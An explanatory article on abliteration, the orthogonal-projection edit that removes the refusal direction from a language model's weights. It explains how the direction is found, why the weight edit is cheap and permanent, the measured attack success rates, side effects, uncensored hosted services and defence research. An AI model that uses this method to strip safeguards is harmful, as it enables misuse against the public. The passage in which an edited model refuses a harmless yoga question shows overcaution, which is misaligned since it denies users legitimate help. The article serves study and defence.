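# Orthogonal projection attacks on language models' latent space, and the research on defending against them

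## What does it mean to project a direction out of a model's latent space?

An orthogonal projection attack, commonly called abliteration, edits a language model to delete one direction from the vector space in which the model does its internal computation. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and much of that refusal depends on a few such directions. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can delete those directions so that the model answers requests it used to refuse. Researchers have proposed defences against the attack since 2024. The projection itself is an older operation that takes one line of vector arithmetic.

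### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To compute these probabilities, it turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors it computes along the way are its activations, and the space that contains them is its latent space. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Activations depend on the prompt, but the weights stay the same after training unless someone edits them.

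Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers pass information to one another through a shared vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this "residual stream" as a running sum: for each token, the initial embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. A layer "reads" from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and "writes" by adding the output of another linear map back in. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work in two steps:

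x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attn is the attention component, which also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, and MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Both only add to the stream, so whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It has no preferred axes, because rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything on its own, and researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

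### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, an earlier technology that assigns each word one fixed vector. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", suggesting that a single vector represents the gender difference in both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples to the strong form include some models' arrangement of the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral.

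Plenty of evidence supports the weak form, but it does not generalize well. In one experiment recounted in the survey, researchers trained linear probes (linear classifiers that take activations as input) on a model of the board game Othello. The probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers probed for "my stone" versus "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99 per cent with the same kind of model and the same boards. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. Finding a refusal direction in one chat model therefore does not guarantee that another chat model has one.

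*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why directions appear. It shows, in a simplified model of text, that next-token prediction and the built-in bias of gradient descent together favour linear representations. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer. Edits to refusal affect earlier layers, where the evidence for linearity comes from experiments.

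To find a direction, the simplest recipe is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on prompts that have some property and on prompts that lack it, averages the activations of each group at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀, and r = δ / ‖δ‖

Dividing δ by its length ‖δ‖ gives r, which has a length of one. For refusal, the two groups are harmful and harmless requests. Computing r requires no training, and a small set of prompts is enough.

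EleutherAI, a research group, has published a proof that partly explains why such a crude estimate works. If a linear score predicts the property better than a constant guess would, under the usual kinds of loss function, its coefficient vector must make an acute angle with δ. If the angle were not acute, examples with the property would score no higher on average than examples without it, and by Jensen's inequality the score could then predict no better than a constant. A push along δ therefore moves the score in the right direction, whichever such linear readout the later layers use.

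### The projection, with numbers

Any activation x splits into a part along r and a part at right angles to r. The dot product r·x gives the size of the first part. Projecting r out means subtracting that part:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

For example, in three dimensions, the vector r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) has length one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The component of x = (2, 1, 5) along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2. Subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from x leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 5). Since r·x′ = 0.48 − 0.48 + 0 = 0, x′ has no component along r, and a second projection would not change it.

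The projection leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged. The third coordinate is still 5, and the component along (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is perpendicular to r, is still 1. Of all the vectors with no component along r, x′ is the closest to x. The projection removes the component along r, which was 2, and that value can't be recovered from x′. The vector (6.2, 6.6, 5), whose component along r is 9, also projects to (0.8, −0.6, 5). Two activations that differ only along r therefore become identical, and later layers have no information with which to distinguish them. In a stream of several thousand dimensions, the projection removes one dimension.

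The removed dimension may also have carried part of another concept. Suppose that concept has the direction c = (1, 0, 0), which overlaps with r by 0.6. The projection turns c into (0.64, −0.48, 0), which has a length of 0.8, so c loses a fifth of its length. This loss doesn't affect a layer that reads the concept along a direction perpendicular to r. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of two concepts, "cat" and "happy", whose vectors are not perpendicular but which a pair of probes can read without error, because each probe is perpendicular to the other concept's vector. Projecting out the "cat" vector would not change the "happy" probe's reading, but a layer that read "happy" along its own vector would get a distorted value. This is one reason the side effects of a projection differ from model to model and have to be measured.

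Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that setting a component to zero is not always the same as removing a concept, because typical activations can lie far from zero.

### An operation from fairness research

This technique was developed to remove gender from representations. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction in word embeddings trained on Google News. It removed that direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as "receptionist", and kept it in words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen". Before the edit, the occupations furthest towards "softball" on an axis from softball to football included "receptionist", "waitress" and "registered nurse". Afterwards, "infielder" and "major leaguer" had replaced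 them near the top of the list.

Removing one hand-picked direction turned out not to be enough. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from data. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the classifier's direction, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100 per cent to 49.3. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 per cent, because INLP is designed to remove only the information that linear classifiers can use.

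*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, a 2022 paper on removing protected attributes, found that projecting out a single direction, the difference in means, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less. INLP did better on one test of biased associations.

*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, explained why a year later by proving that, again under standard (convex) losses, linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean. Erasing a concept with two classes therefore requires removing the difference between their means. Projecting out r changes that difference from δ to δ − r(r·δ), which is zero because r points along δ.

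LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also shifts each activation along δ, but it sets the size of the shift based on how the data vary in every direction, so that the means become equal with the smallest possible average change. The result is an oblique projection, whereas basic abliteration uses the orthogonal one. Later layers of a deep network could rebuild the concept from nonlinear traces, so Belrose and colleagues apply the eraser at every layer in turn.

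Even the linear guarantee is limited. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when two groups have equal means. For example, if one group scores −1, −1 and 2 and the other scores 1, 1 and −2, both average zero, but the first group's member scores higher in five of the nine possible pairs.

These gaps are serious for someone who wants to protect a job applicant's gender, because a fresh classifier might exploit them. They matter much less to someone who wants to disable a safeguard, because the later layers of a finished model are fixed. If those layers rely on the component along r to trigger refusal, removing r removes the signal they use, even where a new probe could still find traces of the same information elsewhere. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states that applying either INLP or LEACE to refusal would remove the refusal.

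### Refusal training and published weights

A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it is given. Developers then fine-tune it, either on example dialogues or on judgements of which of two answers is better, so that it follows ordinary instructions and declines harmful ones. The results of this training are stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and general knowledge, so there is no separate refusal component that a developer could lock.

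This matters less for a hosted model, which users reach only through the developer's servers. Brugere and colleagues note that the host can add input filters, rate limits, monitoring, and revocable access. Sophisticated attackers still succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. But the host can watch those attempts and patch the system or withdraw it.

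None of this applies once a developer publishes the weights. Users run an open-weight model on their own machines, where they can inspect every activation and change every parameter, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The copies are also hard to track, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* estimated in November 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, so the capabilities at stake are recent.

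Most defences assume the same kind of attacker. As Brugere and colleagues describe it, the attacker has the model's weights, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and unlimited computing time, and chooses where and how strongly to apply the projection. The defender acts once, before release, without seeing the attacker's prompts. Brugere and colleagues exclude harmful fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model further on harmful examples, and treat it as a separate threat. This is a reasonable way to isolate one attack, but a real attacker could use both. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that any safeguard in an open-weight model must also survive adversarial fine-tuning. It mentions proposals to encrypt parameters so that a model runs only with authorisation, which nobody has yet demonstrated at the scale of frontier models.

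### How researchers score an attack or a defence

The main measure in most experiments is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the attacked model complies with, according to a judge that is usually another model. Some researchers also count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues use both kinds of measure, but warn that phrase-matching cannot show whether an answer is coherent or harmful.

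A low attack success rate can also mislead, because a model scores zero if it answers everything with gibberish or changes the subject. Brugere and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on a single harm score, which counts such answers as safe. Attack success rate needs to be reported with other measures, including over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A high over-refusal rate shows when a defence has lowered attack success by making the model refuse nearly everything.

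Researchers also use capability benchmarks to check whether a defence or an attack has damaged a model's general abilities. The usual one is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects from school mathematics to law. Researchers compare the model's scores before and after the change. They test attacks as well as defences because an attacker gains little from a badly damaged model. A model can answer MMLU questions correctly and still ramble when it writes a paragraph, so Brugere and colleagues score coherence and directness separately.

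## What did the refusal-direction experiments of 2024 show?

Arditi and colleagues first described their work in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (April 2024), and published the full paper in June. They had set out to find a refusal circuit, meaning the neurons and attention heads that produce a refusal. They found a rough outline of one but learned little from it, so they turned to a simpler hypothesis, that many different kinds of harmful requests all activate one intermediate feature, which then triggers the refusal. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

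Others had already come close to this result. The forum post credits Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 added a "harmfulness" direction to the model Vicuna 13B and raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues had steered a model's multiple-choice answers towards or away from refusal, but their method did not stop the model from refusing in ordinary text. Arditi and colleagues' new claim was that removing one direction would stop these refusals.

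### Choosing a direction

The experiments covered 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, at every layer and at several token positions between the end of the request and the start of the answer.

This gave the researchers many candidate directions per model. They tested each one on separate validation prompts and kept the one whose removal suppressed refusal most. The chosen direction also had to induce refusal when added, and removing it had to leave the model's behavior on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. They rejected candidates from the last layers because removing one might only block a word, such as "I", that many refusals begin with.

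Picking the best of many candidates can make a result look better than it is, so the final tests used prompts from neither the estimation set nor the validation set.

### Removing the direction and adding it

The removal test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. When Arditi and colleagues projected out the refusal direction at every layer and token, refusals dropped and the models produced unsafe answers. They scored the answers in two ways, by searching for refusal phrases and by using Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that labels text safe or unsafe. The two scores sometimes disagreed. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one edited Llama 3 model explained that no such evidence exists, which is neither a refusal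 nor a harmful answer.

In the opposite test, the researchers added the difference-in-means vector at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. The models began refusing these too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga could be dangerous.

Showing that the direction causes refusal requires both removing it and adding it. Harmful and harmless requests produce activations that differ along this direction, but this is only a correlation, and the model might not use the difference. Removing the direction shows that refusal depends on it, but the edit might have stopped refusal by breaking something more general. Adding the direction shows that it can trigger refusal, but not that the model normally refuses this way. If a direction passes both tests and the model otherwise behaves normally,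 its effect on refusal is hard to explain as a side effect.

The paper's selection rule weakens the addition test a little, because it already required a direction that could induce refusal. In the forum post, the researchers chose directions only for their ability to suppress refusal, and the same directions still induced it when added.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, though later researchers have contested this. Arditi's team used "refusal direction" as a label for the vector's effect and left open what it represents, which may be "harm", "danger", or no concept that people have a word for.

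The experiments also examined a different kind of attack, which appends a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string sharply reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length left it high. This was only one string on one model, but it suggests that some prompt attacks suppress the same signal that the projection removes.

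### Why an edit to the weights gives the same model

Directional ablation requires extra code that alters activations while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues proved that a one-time change to the weights has exactly the same effect. Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, t its input, and x the stream before it writes. After the write, the stream is x + Wt. Let P stand for I − rrᵀ, the matrix that projects out r, where I is the identity matrix. Ablating the new activation gives:

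P(x + Wt) = Px + PWt

If x already has no component along r, then Px = x, and so:

P(x + Wt) = x + W′t, where W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

The right-hand side is what an ordinary, unmonitored model computes if its weights contain W′ instead of W. The proof also needs x to have no component along r. The stream starts as the token's embedding, so editing the embedding matrix in the same way removes the component at the start. Every edited matrix after that adds nothing along r, so the component stays at zero through all the layers. The two versions of the model therefore have identical activations and outputs. The edit has to cover everything that writes to the stream, including any bias terms, because the equivalence fails if anything can still write along r.

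We can check this with the vector r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the earlier example. Suppose the stream holds (0.8, −0.6, 5), which has no component along r, and a layer adds (1, 0, 2). The sum is (1.8, −0.6, 7), whose component along r is 0.6, and removing that component leaves (1.44, −1.08, 7). An edited layer would have added (0.64, −0.48, 2) instead, which gives the same result.

Ablation of activations ends when someone switches off the extra code, but the weight edit is saved in the model file, so anyone who downloads the file gets a model with the direction already removed. Nobody can compute W from W′ alone, because the projection discards information. W′ has the same shape as W, so the edited model is no larger or slower than the original.

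The edit is also cheap to make. It needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5.

### How well the edit worked

They compared the edited models with the unedited ones on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another benchmark. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Unedited | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
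|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

A system prompt is an instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, and the edited Llama 2 models still declined most requests when it was included. The wording alone does not explain this, because the same prompt lowered the edited Qwen 7B's attack success rate only from 79.2 to 75.5 per cent. Some models can apparently still follow an instruction to decline harmful requests after the refusal direction is removed. This offers little protection against someone who has the weights, because they can leave out the system prompt.

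The edit still works on newer models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that they are not uniformly harder to strip of refusal than their predecessors. Anthropic abliterated GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in 2026, and the model's refusal rate fell to 6 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are unsafe, but the figure is in line with the earlier results.

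### What else the edit changed

On most benchmarks the edited models scored about as well as the originals. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 per cent on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which had smaller but statistically significant losses on two tests.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, was the exception. Scores on it fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. The drop may therefore come from how the edited models handle sensitive subjects rather than from a loss of knowledge.

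Later work on specialised uses found the same pattern in one case and much larger losses in another. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) examines models that handle court documents, where refusals and softened language make it harder to describe a crime. Abliteration ended over-refusal on a standard test and changed scores on three general benchmarks by at most one point each, but it lowered the TruthfulQA score by 7.1 points. It also raised compliance with harmful requests from 14.5 to 55.5 per cent. In a manual check of summaries, the unedited model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence that the edited model kept.

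*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reported larger losses. One heavily edited model's scores on general tasks fell by an average of 12.3 per cent relative to the original, and by 27.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its reasoning was as long as before but more often wrong. Yet its output on the prompts used to tune the edit had barely changed, so a check on prompts unlike the eventual task can miss serious damage.

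The effects of the edit also depend on the model family. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), edited models based on Llama kept most of their reasoning ability and could still critique and correct their own harmful answers. In Gemma 2 and especially Qwen 2.5 models, recognising that something was wrong no longer seemed to lead to acting on it.

Capability tests can also miss changes in how a model makes judgements. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares edited and unedited models over 21,600 decisions, using a prompt that the researchers registered in advance. In both model families tested, the edited versions were more optimistic. They also gave longer justifications and used fewer words of uncertainty, two effects the researchers had not predicted. Weaker instruction-following did not explain the shifts. Expressed confidence rose in one family and fell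 in the other, so abliteration does not produce a single personality. The researchers traced an earlier finding, that the edit removes doubt, to a faulty comparison between two models compressed in different ways.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a strange side effect of removing the refusal direction. Its experiments add a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's residual stream and then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Gemma 3 27B answered yes in 10.8 per cent of these trials before the removal and 63.8 per cent after it. It named the right concept in 24.1 per cent, up from 4.6. False alarms in trials without an injection rose from zero to 7.3 per cent, so a general tendency to answer yes could account for only a small part of the gain. Four other models gave similar results.

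The researchers think this happens because safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and because this denial partly depends on the refusal direction. As support, they found that training models on examples that affirm such states also raised detection. However, the edited Gemma became incoherent when they injected vectors at higher strengths, so the edit made it more fragile in at least one respect.

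### From a research result to a product

In June 2024, the tutorial *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (Labonne, 2024) brought the name "abliteration" to a wide audience. Labonne credits a forum post by Arditi and colleagues. A developer known as FailSpy had published an implementation earlier that year, according to *What is abliteration*, a page from a company that now sells access to abliterated models.

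Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News). NPR attributes the growth partly to tools that automate the edit, so users no longer need to understand it. The story also cites research by NCITE, a counter-terrorism consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models on the site outnumber models stripped of safeguards by other methods.

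The count does not measure how many people use these models or what they use them for. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj noted that there was little empirical evidence about modified open-weight models.

Large models used to have some protection because they require so much hardware. Running an abliterated GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. In 2026 a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration removed that obstacle by offering an edited GLM-5.3 as a hosted service. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* quotes the company's claim that "everything else is left alone" when it removes refusal. The studies of side effects give reason to doubt that claim until someone tests the model, though the company may have edited it carefully. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's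 models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

### The dispute over their use

The arguments for these models come mostly from people who work in security. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR they can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Abliteration's co-founder, Devon, argues that defenders have to reproduce what attackers do and work as fast as possible, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

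Refusals do hinder defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM 5.2 to fight off an attacker after a commercial model refused to help (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). The episode is good evidence for having open-weight models available, but weaker evidence that defenders need abliterated ones. SC Media reports that some security firms value abliterated models for advanced testing, while others would rather fine-tune existing models for that purpose.

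Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of the automated tools, told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what AI may say. He argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He sees a model as a tool like a search engine, and expects criminals to use it as they use other tools.

Hunter thinks police could use abliterated models, but he worries about the encouragement they give as well as the information. Some respond cheerfully to violent plans, which he fears could push an isolated person further. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert cited by SC Media, compares the models to sociopaths and expects people to use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects that American companies are selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

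Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism argues in CTC Sentinel (2026) that safeguards can probably be removed from every open-weight model, which could make a release catastrophically irreversible. He wants developers to test resistance to abliteration before they publish weights. However, in his organisation's pilot benchmark, models with their guardrails in place still gave meaningful help in almost a third of responses to requests about preparing terrorist acts. The harm that abliteration adds is therefore the difference between what an edited model will do and what the original already did, which was 41 percentage points in the criminal-law experiments.

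When they published, Arditi and colleagues argued that their method would not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, since fine-tuning could already undo safety training cheaply. They added in the forum post that the original models without safety training were already public. Both points were true in 2024. But if NCITE's count is right, abliteration has since become the most common way to remove safeguards from models on Hugging Face, which suggests that making removal easier had an effect even though other methods already existed.

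Because Abliteration is a host, it could limit misuse in ways that are not possible with a downloaded file. SC Media reports that the company offers customers a moderation layer for setting their own rules but has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Abliteration's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises "zero retention by default", which may appeal to legitimate security teams with confidential work but would make misuse harder to investigate.

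## Is refusal really held in one direction?

Arditi and colleagues claim that one direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. If they are right, developers designing a defence have a single direction to protect or hide. If a model has several such directions, protecting one leaves the others open to attack. If a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal, a projection may remove the refusal but leave the representation of harm intact. Later experiments give some support to each of these possibilities.

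### A projection needs a reference point

Projecting r out relies on the assumption that the component along r is zero when a model is not refusing. Marshall and colleagues see no justification for that assumption, because most behaviors in a network normally have a nonzero level.

Suppose a model's activations have an average component along r of 10 for harmless requests and 14 for harmful ones. Projection moves both averages to 0, which is 10 units from the nearest value the later layers usually receive. Moving the harmful average from 14 to 10 would have been enough to make harmful requests look harmless along r.

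In mathematical terms, the question is whether refusal is a linear function of the activation or an affine one. A linear function, such as r·x, has no constant term. An affine function adds a constant, so it measures how far the component is from some reference value, which is 10 in the example. Marshall and colleagues propose an edit that uses the harmless average as the reference. With μ₀ for the mean activation on harmless requests, μ₁ for the mean on harmful ones, and δ = μ₁ − μ₀ as before, the edit is:

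x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·μ₀) + αδ

The first two terms on the right are the ordinary projection. The third adds back the harmless average along r, and the fourth adds as much refusal as the user chooses through α. The component along r equals the harmless average (10 in the example) at α = 0 and the harmful average (14) at α = 1.

The correction made the greatest difference in a model from the RWKV v5 family. RWKV models are recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a running state instead of using attention. This model produced strings of digits and word fragments after a plain projection, but coherent text once the offset was restored. Marshall and colleagues inspected its activations and found that the projection was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. The plain method may therefore work on many transformers only because their average activations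 on harmless prompts happen to lie close enough to zero along r.

The affine edit did not give complete control of refusal either. Across the ten models tested, the best results came from values of α slightly below 0 and slightly above 1, which suggests that the estimated direction is imperfect or that some of the information lies elsewhere. Replacing the projection with LEACE, the more thorough eraser, did not improve the results and often worsened them. Adding the offset does not always strengthen the attack. On an undefended Qwen2.5 7B, Brugere and colleagues measured an average harm score (from 0 to 1) of 0.58 after the affine edit and 0.80 after the plain projection.

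Under the affine account, a developer can't protect a model by arranging its activations so that a plain projection ruins its output, as it did in RWKV. An attacker could avoid the damage by restoring the offset.

### Cones of refusal directions

A difference in means is only one way to find a direction, and the result depends on which prompts a researcher averages. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used gradient descent to search for vectors that behave as a refusal direction should. Adding more of such a vector should make refusal steadily more likely. Projecting it out should make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its answers to harmless ones.

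The vectors they found had milder side effects than the difference in means. Across seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the drop in TruthfulQA score was 40 per cent smaller on average when these vectors were removed instead. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, scored 70.8 before any edit, 63.3 after removal of the difference in means, and 67.9 after removal of the optimised vector. Part of the TruthfulQA drop that Arditi and colleagues observed may therefore come from a crude estimate of the direction rather than from removing refusal itself.

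The search also turned up whole regions of refusal directions, which Wollschläger and colleagues call concept cones. A cone with N dimensions consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

and b₁ to b_N are perpendicular vectors of length one. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of a plane that lies between b₁ and b₂. The weights can't be negative because a step along −b₁ would weaken refusal while the other vectors strengthened it. The training procedure samples directions from inside the cone and adjusts the b vectors until the samples, too, have both of the required properties.

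All the models tested had cones of up to five dimensions, but as the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect on refusal. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported larger cones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream leaves room for more distinct directions. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

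In these experiments, removing just one direction was often enough to suppress refusal. Refusal would have survived if the directions were backups for one another. Extra dimensions of this kind therefore give an attacker more targets rather than making refusal sturdier. Other work has found features that do look like backups. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Prakash and colleagues of "hydra" features, which stay dormant until something suppresses the refusal features that come before them.

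### Why perpendicular directions can still affect each other

A simpler explanation for the cones is that the directions might all provide input to the same mechanism at different points, so that removing any of them deprives it of input it needs. This could be true even though the b vectors are perpendicular.

Projecting out a vector v leaves the component along a perpendicular vector r unchanged at the edited layer, but later layers can carry information from one direction to the other. Suppose that r = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and x = (2, 3), and that the next layer adds the component along v to the component along r. Without the edit, the component along r grows from 2 to 5. Projecting out v first changes x to (2, 0), so the next layer adds nothing and the component along r stays at 2, less than half its usual value.

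Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect in real models. They trained a refusal direction to be exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then removed each in turn while the model processed 128 harmful instructions. Removing either one weakened the other in the later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Because the test covers every layer, it detects both direct overlap between the directions and influence that travels through the network.

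Wollschläger and colleagues added a penalty for violating this condition, and the search still found directions that controlled refusal. They repeated it several times, each time requiring independence from the difference in means and from every direction already found. The later directions were weaker, but all of them suppressed refusal far more often than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together had a greater effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a greater effect than removing the difference in means. Removing several mean differences from different layers brought no similar gain. This suggests that the mean differences are versions of one signal, while the independent directions capture separate parts of refusal.

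Gradient descent may find directions that disrupt refusal but that the model never uses when it reads ordinary text. Wollschläger and colleagues checked this by searching for strings of text that would suppress one of the independent directions. The strings they found made the model comply 36 per cent of the time, about as often as removing the direction did, so text can suppress at least one of the directions. Because the strings were adversarial, the experiment doesn't show how much the direction contributes to everyday refusals.

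All of the searches also used the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues had generated with the help of the mean-difference direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also can't rule out refusal regions that the search missed, so a defender who protects every direction found so far can't be sure the list is complete.

### Eleven directions with much the same effect

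Joad and colleagues studied refusals made for different reasons. A chat model may decline a request because it is dangerous, leaves out necessary information, requires an ability the model lacks, or assumes that the model has a body. They computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 such categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

In Gemma, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over missing information or abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions are distinct but related.

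The similarities alone are weak evidence that the directions are related, because for 10 of the 11 categories the researchers subtracted the same baseline, the average of one pool of harmless prompts. If the baseline and the averages for two categories are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Categories with nothing in common except the baseline could produce similarities of this size. Evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from experiments that add or remove the directions.

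Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Joad and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unmodified model got half of each group wrong. With any one direction added, the model refused at least 92 per cent of the prompts that called for refusal and at least 93 per cent of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that the model is not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

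A model that refuses almost everything will get similar scores whichever direction caused it, so the comparison at full strength is not very informative. Weaker additions also produced broadly similar trade-offs between refusal and over-refusal, though the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left both rates where they had started, at about 50 per cent.

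Removing the directions had less uniform effects. The figures below are the percentages of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing after a removal.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest single category | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Strongest single category | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| One direction estimated from all 11 categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

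A direction estimated from one category usually transferred poorly to the others, but a single direction estimated from a mixture of categories suppressed most refusals in all three models. This partly restores Arditi and colleagues' claim that a single direction mediates refusal. It also means that a defence can look better than it is if it is tested against a direction estimated from a narrow range of prompts.

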